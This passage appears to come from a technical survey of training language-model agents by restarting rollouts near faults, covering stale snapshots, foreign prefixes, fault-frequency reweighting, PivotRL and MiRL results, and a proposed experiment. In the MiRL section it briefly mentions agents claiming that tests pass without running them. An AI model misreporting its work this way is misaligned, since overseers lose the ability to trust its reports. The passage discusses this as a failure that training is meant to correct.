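Editing a recorded run can easily produce a conversation that no sequence of actions would create. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) describes inserting a mistake into an expert's run by adding a wrong tool call, a made-up reply such as "Tool returned no results", and a thought noting that the last call failed. The expert's original action then follows unchanged. The wrong call always uses a tool the agent has, which keeps the text plausible. But the inserted call never ran, so the environment is unchanged and there is nothing to repair. A policy trained on many such states could learn that it can carry on after a mistake without repairing anything.

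The symptom is that the policy's success rate rises from the edited states but not after similar faults in complete runs. To avoid this, the trainer can create each state by executing real actions in the sandbox, as Florensa and colleagues did with their robots. Restarting a few steps before the fault also helps, because the policy then writes the most recent part of the conversation itself.

### Prefixes from another model

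A prefix written by another model can differ from the trained model's own in wording, reasoning and mistakes. Wording seems to matter least. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 1,000 hard mathematics problems, using as prefixes correct solutions cut off between 40% and 80% of their length. A quarter of the training problems had no prefix. For a Llama model, prefixes from a Qwen model worked about as well as its own.

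The policy didn't just copy the approach in the prefix, either. On one problem, nearly 90% of its continuations at first used a theorem that many of the prefixes mentioned. Training made that theorem less common and increased the use of another, which had appeared in under 2% of continuations. The same shift occurred when the model solved the problem from the beginning.

Setlur and colleagues also prove that adding such prefixes doesn't change which policy is best on the original problems, as long as every prefix comes from a correct solution and a single optimal policy could have produced them all. The proof can therefore cover restarts from late states in successful runs, but not restarts from mistakes in failed runs.

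Missing reasoning could be a bigger problem for agents. Some recorded runs contain only tool calls and results, because the model's provider hides its reasoning or the log omits it. A policy that normally reasons before each call then continues from 40 calls that show no reasoning. It may start acting without reasoning too, and it lacks information that appeared only in the missing reasoning, such as a suspicion about one batch. No published experiment seems to have isolated this effect. A trainer can look for it by comparing the length of the policy's reasoning just after a restart with its length at the same stage of the policy's own runs. If the reasoning after a restart is much shorter, the trainer can restart from an earlier point or use only prefixes that the policy wrote.

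There is better evidence that the mistakes in a prefix matter. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) compares two ways of training a model that searches for documents over several rounds. One version trained on histories with only correct documents, the other on histories it had produced itself. In 1,358 test cases where the history already contained a wrong document, removing the wrong documents raised the first version's success rate by 11.3 points, from 20.8% to 32.1%, but the second's by only 2.2 points, from 33.1% to 35.3%.

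*Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) reports a similar result for agents trained by imitation. The researchers restarted four trained models from the same 100 faulty histories in each of three environments. The model trained on a student's histories with a teacher's corrections recovered most often. The two models trained on the teacher's histories, one with the teacher's actions and one with the student's, beat a purely self-trained model when they began at the start of the task. When restarted from the faulty histories, they did only about as well as the self-trained model, and tests from ordinary starts would not have shown that their advantage disappeared there.

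The order of the training data may matter too. Training on the teacher's complete runs did better for the first three rounds, but training on student histories with teacher corrections had overtaken it by round five. So it may be reasonable to start with expert prefixes and replace them with the policy's own states later.

*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) describes a test that could show whether a foreign prefix makes a policy perform worse. The test takes a question the model can solve, keeps the first part of the model's solution, and then inserts some of the model's reasoning about a different question. If the model keeps following the inserted text, it will get the answer wrong. For a coding agent, a trainer could instead insert a few harmless steps from another model and measure how much the agent's success rate falls.

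### Snapshots that go stale

A snapshot from the policy's own run becomes off-policy as the policy changes. *ReTerm* (2026), for instance, runs a base model on command-line tasks, restores the states in which it failed and has a stronger model continue from there. The base model then learns from about 10,000 successful recoveries. These states are up to date for a single round of imitation. If reinforcement learning continued from them for weeks, the policy would keep practising how to repair mistakes it no longer made, and the saved states would not include its new ones.

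In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) took mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model nearly always solved, found its rare wrong solutions and trained it to continue from prefixes of them. Its average score on five benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 44.5%. Training on the same problems without prefixes raised the score to only 40.7%.

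The scores stopped rising after 600 training steps. Another 600 steps with the old prefixes brought no improvement, but 600 steps with prefixes from the new model's mistakes raised the average to 45.0%. The gain is small, and could be due to the old prefixes being easier as much as to a change in the policy's mistakes.

To tell whether snapshots are stale, the trainer can compare the policy's success rate from stored states with its rate from fresh ones at the same stage of the task. If the policy succeeds in 70% of runs from fresh states but 45% from stored ones, the stored prefixes probably contain problems it no longer creates. The rate can also be higher from stored states, when the policy has learned to handle its old mistakes but makes new ones.

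### Early steps that get no credit

In the migration, the agent writes its copy script before step 24. If the script counted the rows after every batch, the agent would notice the missing rows at once. When training restarts after step 31, the script is part of the masked prefix, so the update can't train the agent to write a better one.

Getting better at repair can even weaken the incentive that complete runs give the agent to write a better script. Suppose the agent always repairs the loss when its script records row counts, and repairs it 10% of the time when the script doesn't. In runs with the fault, the better script raises the success rate by 90 points. Once the agent has learned to repair 90% of losses late in the task without row counts, the better script adds only 10 points. This smaller incentive is correct if the return counts only final success, but users may also care about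 the extra hour of work or the damage before the repair.

An agent with this problem recovers from more of its mistakes in complete runs but makes just as many as before. To correct this, some runs have to start before the decision that would have prevented the mistake. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) suggests a way to find that decision. It cuts failed mathematics solutions at ten points and samples 16 continuations from each. In the examples shown, the success rate was high from the early cuts, then dropped sharply and stayed low for later ones. The decision to credit or blame probably lies just before the drop.

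Training on prevention and training on recovery can support each other. *PivotOPD* (2026) replays 72 decisive mistakes in ALFWorld eight times with each of four models, giving 576 attempts per model. The untrained model recovered in 48 attempts, a model trained by standard distillation in 117, a model trained only to prevent such mistakes in 264, and a model trained with the full method, which also teaches recovery, in 419. Learning what the right action would have been evidently also helped with recovery, although the trained models learned by imitating a teacher rather than from rewards.

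### Faults that appear too often

Restarting near faults also changes how strongly a warning sign predicts a fault. Suppose a suspiciously fast copy command appears in 90% of faulty runs and 10% of clean ones. If half of the training runs are faulty, a run with this sign has a 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90% chance of being faulty. If only 2% of real runs are faulty, the chance is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098), or about 16%.

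The table shows how this affects the success of three simple policies, assuming the task fails if the agent misses a fault or repairs something that was fine, and succeeds otherwise.

| In 1,000 runs | Half are faulty | 2% are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs with the sign | 450 | 18 |
| Clean runs with the sign | 50 | 98 |
| Success if the agent ignores the sign | 50% | 98% |
| Success if it makes a repair at every sign | 90% | 90% |
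| Success if it checks at every sign and repairs only real faults | 95% | 99.8% |

An agent that makes a repair whenever it sees the sign does much better in training than one that ignores the sign, but worse in real use. A reliable check solves this, since it is the best choice at either frequency. A trainer should therefore build exercises in which the agent can find out whether there is a fault before it changes anything. Clean twins don't solve the problem, because the first column already has as many clean runs as faulty ones.

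Each check also adds a step that could ruin the run. If the chance of that is 3%, checking only when the sign appears lowers real success by about 0.35 points, well below the 1.8 points it gains. Checking in every run lowers success by 3 points, more than the 2 points lost by ignoring the fault. Training with half of the runs faulty would still reward checking in every run.

Kim and colleagues found a related effect in their mathematics model, which was trained only to continue from wrong prefixes. The table gives its success rate on 131 problems when it continued from the first 30% of a solution.

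| Model | No prefix | Wrong prefix | Correct prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| After training on wrong prefixes | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |

They call this a mild trade-off, because the model gained more on wrong prefixes than it lost on correct ones. But each model continued from its own solutions, so the rows don't compare models on the same prefixes. If the loss on correct prefixes is real, it would matter more for an agent whose earlier work is nearly always right.

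*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) found no such harm. It compared two copies of a computer-use model, one trained on 8,577 recoveries and the other on the same number of tokens from successful runs. From clean starts, the copy trained on recoveries solved 24.5% of tasks within three attempts, compared with 13.8% for the other. With success rates this low, ordinary runs probably contain many mistakes, so practice at recovery is useful in most of them. A policy that rarely makes mistakes has less to gain from this training, which could also disrupt more of its error-free runs.

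The trainer can detect this distortion by counting the agent's needless checks and repairs in complete runs without a fault. If a sign of a fault also appears in 10% of clean runs, the agent could overreact in about 20 of every 200. If it often does, the trainer should lower the share of faulty runs in training.

### What the remedies cost

**Refreshing prefixes.** For their second round, Kim and colleagues sampled 128 new solutions to each of about 7,500 problems, or 960,000 in all, and gained half a point. For an agent with 1,000 tasks and eight complete 40-step runs per task, each refresh would take 320,000 steps. Saving snapshots from complete runs that training already includes requires less extra sampling. ROME's method can similarly take its expert runs from the policy's own successes.

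Kakade and Langford suggest mixing in complete runs by drawing starting states from (1 − β)μ + βD, where β is the share of ordinary starts. In the second form of their bound, this raises the coefficient by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − β), which is only 1.14 when one run in eight starts at the beginning. They expect the mixture to leave room for progress on the real task, but don't prove it. The mixture also gives the early steps some credit.

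Including complete runs mostly adds steps. If a restarted migration takes 9 steps and a complete one takes 40, then one complete run in eight uses 39% of all steps, two use 60% and four use 82%. Nobody has established the best share of complete runs for agents. Chang and colleagues got their best result with no ordinary starts at all. Kim and colleagues reached 44.5% with prefixes alone and only 42.3% when they added harder problems without prefixes, but the added problems were different ones, not complete attempts at the same ones. Setlur and colleagues found that training only on very long prefixes eventually improved success from the beginning, but slowly. An agent that practises only the last few steps may therefore need many updates before its complete runs improve.

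If the trainer decides which runs are faulty, it can easily correct their frequency by reweighting. With half of the runs faulty in training and 2% in use, each faulty run gets a weight of 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04 and each clean run a weight of 0.98 / 0.5 = 1.96. In a batch of 1,000, the 500 faulty runs then count as much as the 20 expected in ordinary use. This removes nearly all of the extra emphasis on faults. The remaining benefit is less noise. Averaging over 500 faulty runs instead of 20 makes the variance of their part of the update 25 times smaller, though the variance of the clean part roughly doubles.

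Correcting for the prefix is much harder. If the current policy would take each of 20 earlier steps only half as often as the expert did, the whole prefix's weight is about one in a million, and the restart contributes almost nothing. Kakade and Langford reject such weights for goals that the policy can hardly reach, because the weights become exponentially extreme. Setlur and colleagues used a milder version that weights each token separately and limits the weights. They applied it to the expert's text instead of masking that text. The gradients were much noisier than with masked prefixes, and their size jumped sharply at one point. For restarts, it is usually better to leave the prefix unweighted and choose the starting points carefully.

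A final training stage with only ordinary starts and realistic fault rates corrects both how much each state counts in training and what the agent learns from warning signs. It can also reveal that a policy depends on its training conditions, as the Montezuma's Revenge agent's policy did when random action repeats cut its score to 10,000. But late faults become rare again in this stage. If 2% of runs contain the fault and 37% of those reach it, 1,000 migrations take up to 40,000 steps and give the agent about seven chances to practise the repair. The trainer should keep testing the policy from a fixed set of late states during this stage, without training on them, and bring back some restarts if its success there falls.

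## Whether late faults teach more than early ones

Ordinary runs already give a policy plenty of practice with early faults. Snapshots, schedules and corrections for distortion are worth the effort only if practice with late faults teaches the policy more. That could mean three things:

- The same amount of practice raises success on complete tasks by more.
- The policy improves more for the same amount of compute.
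- The practice carries over better to faults at other positions.

Late faults can have one of these advantages without the others.

### A chain with two faults

Suppose a run has one early fault and one late fault, and succeeds if and only if the policy handles both. If the policy handles each with probability 0.4, it succeeds in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of runs. Raising either probability to 0.8 doubles this to 32%, so learning to handle the late fault doesn't improve final success more just because the fault is late.

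In this chain, the trainer gains most by practising whichever fault the policy handles worse. If it handles the two faults with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, success is again 16%. Adding ten percentage points to the higher probability raises success to 18%, while adding them to the lower one raises it to 24%. Real runs often contain more than one fault. In 34 runs, Wang and colleagues recorded a second, causally independent fault that also led to the failure.

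Compute is different, because a restart removes the risk of the steps before the fault but not of those after it. Take the 50-step example again, with a 0.97 chance of success at each ordinary step and 0.5 at the fault. A complete run succeeds 11.2% of the time wherever the fault occurs. A rollout that starts at the fault looks like this:

| Fault at step | Steps per rollout | Success if the policy handles the fault | Groups of eight without signal | Share of the variance in returns due to handling the fault |
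|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46 | 25% | 34% | 15% |
| 20 | 31 | 40% | 17% | 25% |
| 40 | 11 | 74% | 3% | 58% |

The rest of the variance comes from luck in the later steps. Restarting at the late fault therefore gives a much clearer signal with a quarter as many steps, and it also skips the steps before step 40. But this advantage exists only because the late fault is near the end of the task. If the trainer can check the repair directly, a rollout from the early fault can stop soon after the fault and give just as clear a signal in as few steps.

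In complete runs, learning to handle an early fault also gives the policy more practice with later ones. In the two-fault chain, only 40% of runs initially reach the second fault. Once the policy handles the first fault 80% of the time, twice as many runs reach the second.

The chain treats the two skills as separate, so it can't predict transfer between them. If noticing and repairing faults is one skill, practice at either position could raise both probabilities to 0.8 and success to 64%. That gain would matter far more than where the practice took place.

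### What breaks the symmetry

Position does matter once the chain's assumptions fail, but not always in favour of late faults.

Partial reward favours learning from early faults, because handling one raises the reward more. Suppose the agent earns 1/50 of the reward for each step it completes in a 50-step task, and an unhandled fault ends the run. Handling a fault at step 5 and finishing the task raises the reward from 0.08 to 1, while doing the same at step 40 raises it only from 0.78 to 1. This difference disappears if an unhandled late fault also destroys the earlier work, as when an agent deletes the only complete table.

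Failing at a late fault wastes more steps than failing at an early one, which is a reason to favour late faults in training. Suppose a user reruns a 50-step task until it succeeds, and the agent handles the fault half of the time. If each failed run ends at the fault and there are no other errors, the user needs 55 steps on average when the fault is at step 5, and 90 when it is at step 40. Raising the chance of handling the fault to 0.8 saves about 4 steps in the first case and 30 in the second. A return of 1 or 0 for the final result doesn't count these wasted steps.

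Early errors can also make later steps harder. Suppose each step normally succeeds 99% of the time, but only 95% of the time after an unhandled fault, because the agent is working from a false belief. Handling a fault at step 5 then raises the chance of completing the task from 9% to 61%, while handling one at step 40 raises it from 40% to 61%. This kind of damage seems to be common. Wang and colleagues found that in 71 runs, the fault first corrupted the agent's knowledge of the task, such as its plan or its belief about what a page showed.

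The phone-agent tests by Lim and colleagues, described earlier, are the best measurement of how the value of a repair changes with position. Undoing an error helped most when the error came early, and a good first repair step helped only when the error came later. The balance shifted toward the repair step by 12.2 points (95% interval 4.1 to 20.8) between errors after at most three steps and errors after seven or more. But the repair step helped most after four to six steps (a gain of 7.6 points), so the results don't show that repair becomes steadily more valuable. The tests also measured how well agents performed, not what they would learn from practice.

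A longer context probably makes late faults harder to diagnose. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested models that judge other agents' runs. On the longest quarter of the runs, their accuracy fell more at finding the first error than at judging single steps. An agent looking back from step 40 for an error has a similar job. If it does this badly, it has more to gain from practice, but it may also fail too often for the practice to give any training signal.

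An agent also has fewer steps left in which to discover a late fault. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that later tool calls may reveal an injected error, reveal it only after it has done harm, or never reveal it. An agent with 45 steps left may come across a result that contradicts the error by chance, but with 10 left it usually has to look for one.

Some evidence suggests that the end of a task deserves attention. According to *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), failed runs have substantially more first errors than successful ones near the beginning and the end. *STARE-VLA* (2025) trained simulated robots with extra feedback for each stage of a task, then removed the feedback from one stage at a time. Success fell moderately without the feedback for reaching or grasping, and by more than 20% without it for the final stage, such as placing one cube on another. But those final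 stages also needed the most precision, so the experiment can't separate the effect of lateness from that of difficulty.

### Why deeper branches have lower variance

He and colleagues prove a corollary that seems to favour late restarts. When K continuations share a state at step t of the policy's own run, the variance of their advantages is

K / (K − 1) · E[Var(R | s_t)].

This never increases as t increases, because the result becomes more certain as a run goes on. (Their condition for equality is wrong for tasks that give a reward only at the end, since it always holds there. The variance actually stays the same only if nothing between the two steps changes the chance of success.)

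Lower variance isn't the same as more learning, however. Suppose half of all runs succeed, and the early steps gradually decide which ones. With four continuations per state, the figures could be:

| Branch at | Success rates, each in half of the states | Variance of the advantage | Groups without signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 5 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 16% |
| Step 40 | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.06 | 81% |
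| The end | 1 and 0 | 0 | 100% |

At the end, the variance is zero and the policy learns nothing, because all continuations from a state have the same result.

The corollary concerns the total variance from a state, which has two parts:

Var(R | s) = Var_a(Q(s, a)) + E_a[Var(R | s, a)].

The first part comes from differences between the actions, which the policy can learn from. The second comes from luck after the action. A good restart state has a large first part and a small second part. A late fault can meet both conditions, as in the last row of the earlier table, but at an ordinary late step both parts are usually very small.

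He and colleagues also compared rules for choosing branch points. On WebShop, with four branch points and four siblings at each, success was:

| Branch points | Success |
|---|---|
| Lowest entropy | 60.8% |
| Uniformly random | 64.5% |
| Equally spaced | 65.2% |
| Highest entropy | 67.8% |
| Largest differences in value, from a separate value network | 68.4% |

The standard deviation between seeds was 1.2 to 1.7 points, so the second and third rows are effectively equal, as are the last two. Branching where the policy assigns high probability to one action was worse than branching at random. None of the rules chooses branch points by depth, so the experiment doesn't show whether late branches teach more than early ones.

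The choice of state also mattered in other branching experiments. In *Branching On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a rule that combined entropy with a measure of disagreement beat random branching by 7.1 points on familiar ALFWorld tasks and 9.0 on unfamiliar ones. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) compares branching at a fixed depth with choosing the branch point by content. On mathematics problems, branching where the model's expected answer shifted scored 3.8 points higher than always branching at the midpoint, and 7.3 points higher when the method used more of the expected answer.

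*Skill or Skip?* (2026) tried branching at every point where an agent could use a stored skill. At many of these points, using the skill and skipping it led to the same result, so the extra branches yielded fewer useful comparisons per game than branches at selected points.

### PivotRL

*PivotRL* (2026), by researchers at NVIDIA and UC Berkeley, selects steps by how much their outcomes vary. It starts from recorded expert runs.

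1. It cuts each run into steps and treats the state before each expert action as a candidate.
2. From each candidate, the policy samples several actions before training begins, and a verifier scores them. The method keeps a state only if some actions pass and some fail, and if the average score is low enough that the step is still hard.
3. During training, the policy samples a group of actions from each kept state, and the environment runs only as far as the verifier needs.
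4. An action earns a reward of 1 if the verifier accepts it as equivalent to the expert's. The verifier can be a format check, a task-specific rule or a language model. A GRPO-style update follows.

The selection matters because 71% of randomly sampled steps on two benchmarks gave no signal. The paper also proves that, in an idealised version of the update, the signal's strength at a state is proportional to the standard deviation of the reward there. PivotRL therefore picks states where the variance between actions is large. Because it scores each action almost immediately, luck in later steps hardly affects the result.

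The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model separately for each benchmark and compared PivotRL with imitation of the same expert runs.

| Benchmark | Before training | Imitation | PivotRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (conversations with tools) | 44.35% | 58.44% | 63.81% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 19.07% | 37.40% | 32.67% |
| Terminal-Bench | 5.42% | 13.75% | 20.00% |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 2.50% | 1.50% | 11.30% |

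PivotRL did better on three of the four. On eight benchmarks outside the training domains, imitation lowered the average score by 9.83 points, while PivotRL left it almost unchanged (+0.21).

In an ablation on τ²-Bench, removing the step selection lowered the score from 63.81% to 59.68%, barely above the score for imitation. When the reward also required an exact match with the expert's action, the score fell to 57.34%.

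On software tasks, PivotRL matched the accuracy of reinforcement learning on complete runs with about a quarter of the rollout steps and 5.5 times less wall-clock time. The step count covers only the training samples, not the actions sampled to select the states or the work of producing the expert runs.

These results favour training on selected steps, but PivotRL selects them by outcome, not depth. Its short rollouts also remove much of the compute advantage that late restarts have over early ones. Its reward is also limited for quiet faults, because it depends on what the expert did. If the expert missed the lost rows in the migration, an agent that stops to compare the tables may get no reward.

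### The closest controlled comparisons

*MiRL* (2026) comes closest to testing restarts near an agent's mistakes. Tian, Khan and colleagues looked for kinds of mistakes that a 4-billion-parameter model repeated across command-line tasks, such as claiming that tests pass without running them, and started rollouts just before such a mistake. In the table, changes are added one at a time.

| Training | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
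|---|---|---|
| Random tasks, from the beginning | 43.4% | 17.6% |
| Tasks where these mistakes occur, from the beginning | 37.4% | 16.5% |
| The same tasks, from just before a mistake | 45.3% | 18.0% |
| The same starts, with a reward only if the agent also avoids the mistake | 51.8% | 21.3% |

The effect of restarting is the difference between the second and third rows, 7.9 and 1.5 points. But the selected tasks were harder. When agents trained on them from the beginning, the share of groups in which every rollout failed rose from 27.3% to 42.9%. Compared with ordinary training on random tasks, restarts alone gained only 1.9 and 0.4 points. Most of the overall improvement came with the added reward.

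The smaller differences could be due to chance. The standard error on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was 0.62 points with 16 evaluation runs, so with the three runs used here it would be about 1.4, or 2.0 for a difference between two models. Tian and colleagues also trained each version only once and chose the final checkpoint by its score on Terminal-Bench Lite.

The study didn't vary how late the mistakes occurred, and its method of restoring states probably favours early ones. It replayed the recorded commands and kept a prefix only if every output matched exactly, which left 219 of 640 prefixes. If each command gives the same output 95% of the time, a prefix of five commands would pass this test 77% of the time, and one of 40 commands only 13%.

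Tian and colleagues also tested PivotRL on random tasks, using about the same GPU budget as training on complete runs. PivotRL raised the untrained model's score on Terminal-Bench Lite by 14.4 points, compared with 10.6 for training on complete runs. This independently supports training on selected steps, though each method was again trained only once.

Guo, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Dense Exploration for LLM Reinforcement Learning via Pivot-Driven Resampling*, deliberately favour late restarts. They restart only from failed runs and choose a point at relative depth r with a probability proportional to

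r^γ · σ(w·r + b).

The first factor gives more weight to late points, which ordinary runs seldom reach. With the default γ = 2, it is 64 times as large at step 40 of 50 as at step 5. The second factor estimates the chance that the run can still succeed, using values of w and b learned from earlier restarts. It is usually smaller at late points, because a failed run is more likely to contain an irreversible error by then.

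Guo and colleagues' method answered 45.1% of questions correctly on HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires several searches per question. Tree-GRPO, which branches at random points, reached 42.4%. On a similar benchmark, the scores were 43.9% and 43.7%, respectively. However, the methods differ in more than branching depth. Guo and colleagues also concentrate their extra rollouts on one point per failed run and keep the losses from restarts and complete runs separate. They tested different values of γ, but changing γ also changes which mistakes the restart states contain.

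None of the comparisons above isolates the effect of late faults, and no published study appears to train language-model agents on the same fault at different positions with everything else held equal. It is therefore still unknown whether late faults teach more in any of the three senses.

### An experiment that would decide it

The experiment needs a task in which the same fault can occur almost anywhere. One option is a 50-step data pipeline in which each step reads the table the previous step wrote and writes a new one. Once per run, at step 5, 20 or 40, a write silently drops some rows. If the agent notices at once, the repair at every position is to run that step again.

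Each fault position needs two training arms, one with complete runs and one with restarts just before the faulty write. That makes six arms, and a seventh trains on complete runs without faults. All seven start from the same model and get the same token budget, which has to include the tokens used to create the restart states. The six arms with faults include the same share of clean twins.

Policies trained on the same number of tokens can get different amounts of practice with a fault. If every step uses the same number of tokens, a budget of a million steps covers 20,000 complete runs of 50 steps. It also covers about 21,700 restarts at step 5, 32,300 at step 20 or 90,900 at step 40, minus the compute used to create the states. Comparing policies at equal tokens is the right way to measure gain per unit of compute. To find out whether each exercise with a late fault teaches more, the trainer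 should also compare checkpoints saved after the policies have encountered the fault equally often.

All tests start at the true beginning of the task. Each policy is tested with the fault at steps 5, 20 and 40, at two positions that no arm practised (say 10 and 30), and with no fault. If the arm trained at step 40 does better only at step 40, its skill doesn't transfer. If it leads when the arms use equal tokens but not when they get equal practice, the only advantage of late restarts is that each practice attempt uses fewer tokens. The test without faults shows whether any arm has become worse at ordinary work.

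For better fault handling to noticeably raise final success, the ordinary steps must be more reliable than in the earlier examples. If each ordinary step succeeds with probability 0.97, an agent that handles every fault perfectly succeeds in only 22% of complete runs, so better fault handling can make little difference. At 0.99, raising the chance of handling the fault from 0.64 to 0.80 raises final success from 39% to 49%.

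To detect a 10-point difference near 50% success, with 80% power at the usual significance level, each arm needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² = 392

test runs per condition, or roughly 400. Seven arms and six conditions make 16,800 runs, or up to 840,000 steps, which is nearly as many as training one arm.

This leaves out the variation between training seeds. He and colleagues report standard deviations of 1.0 to 2.5 points between seeds. If the true standard deviation is 3 points, detecting a 10-point difference reliably takes about 550 test runs per arm, spread over five separately trained models. With only one trained model per arm, no number of test runs would be enough.

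A fair comparison also depends on how the trainer places the faults and counts the results:

- The trainer should place each fault by progress through the task, because agents take different numbers of steps to reach the same point. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, the median fault fired at step 3, and 42.1% fired at step 1 or 2, so its results say little about late faults.
- Every type of fault should occur at every position. In the same study, timeouts and corrupted values fired at a median of step 2, but missing tools and changed argument names at step 5. Comparing early with late faults there would partly compare different types.
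- Runs that fail before they reach the fault still count as failures. If the trainer leaves them out, each policy gets a score based on a different selection of runs. The share of runs that reached the fault belongs beside the success rate.
- All arms should get the same tasks and the same random faults, which makes the comparison more precise. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) uses a shared set of seeds for this purpose, but also includes the method's name when it computes the seed for each fault. A trainer should leave the name out, or two methods may get different faults.
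- The report of the results should include the timing of each fault and whether a later tool call revealed it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which direct measurements of recovery reversed the conclusions of earlier comparisons, and fault timing was one of the conditions that affected the results.
- The trainer should choose checkpoints on separate tasks and decide before the test how to weight the fault positions. Otherwise, the late arm could win simply because the average gives late faults more weight.
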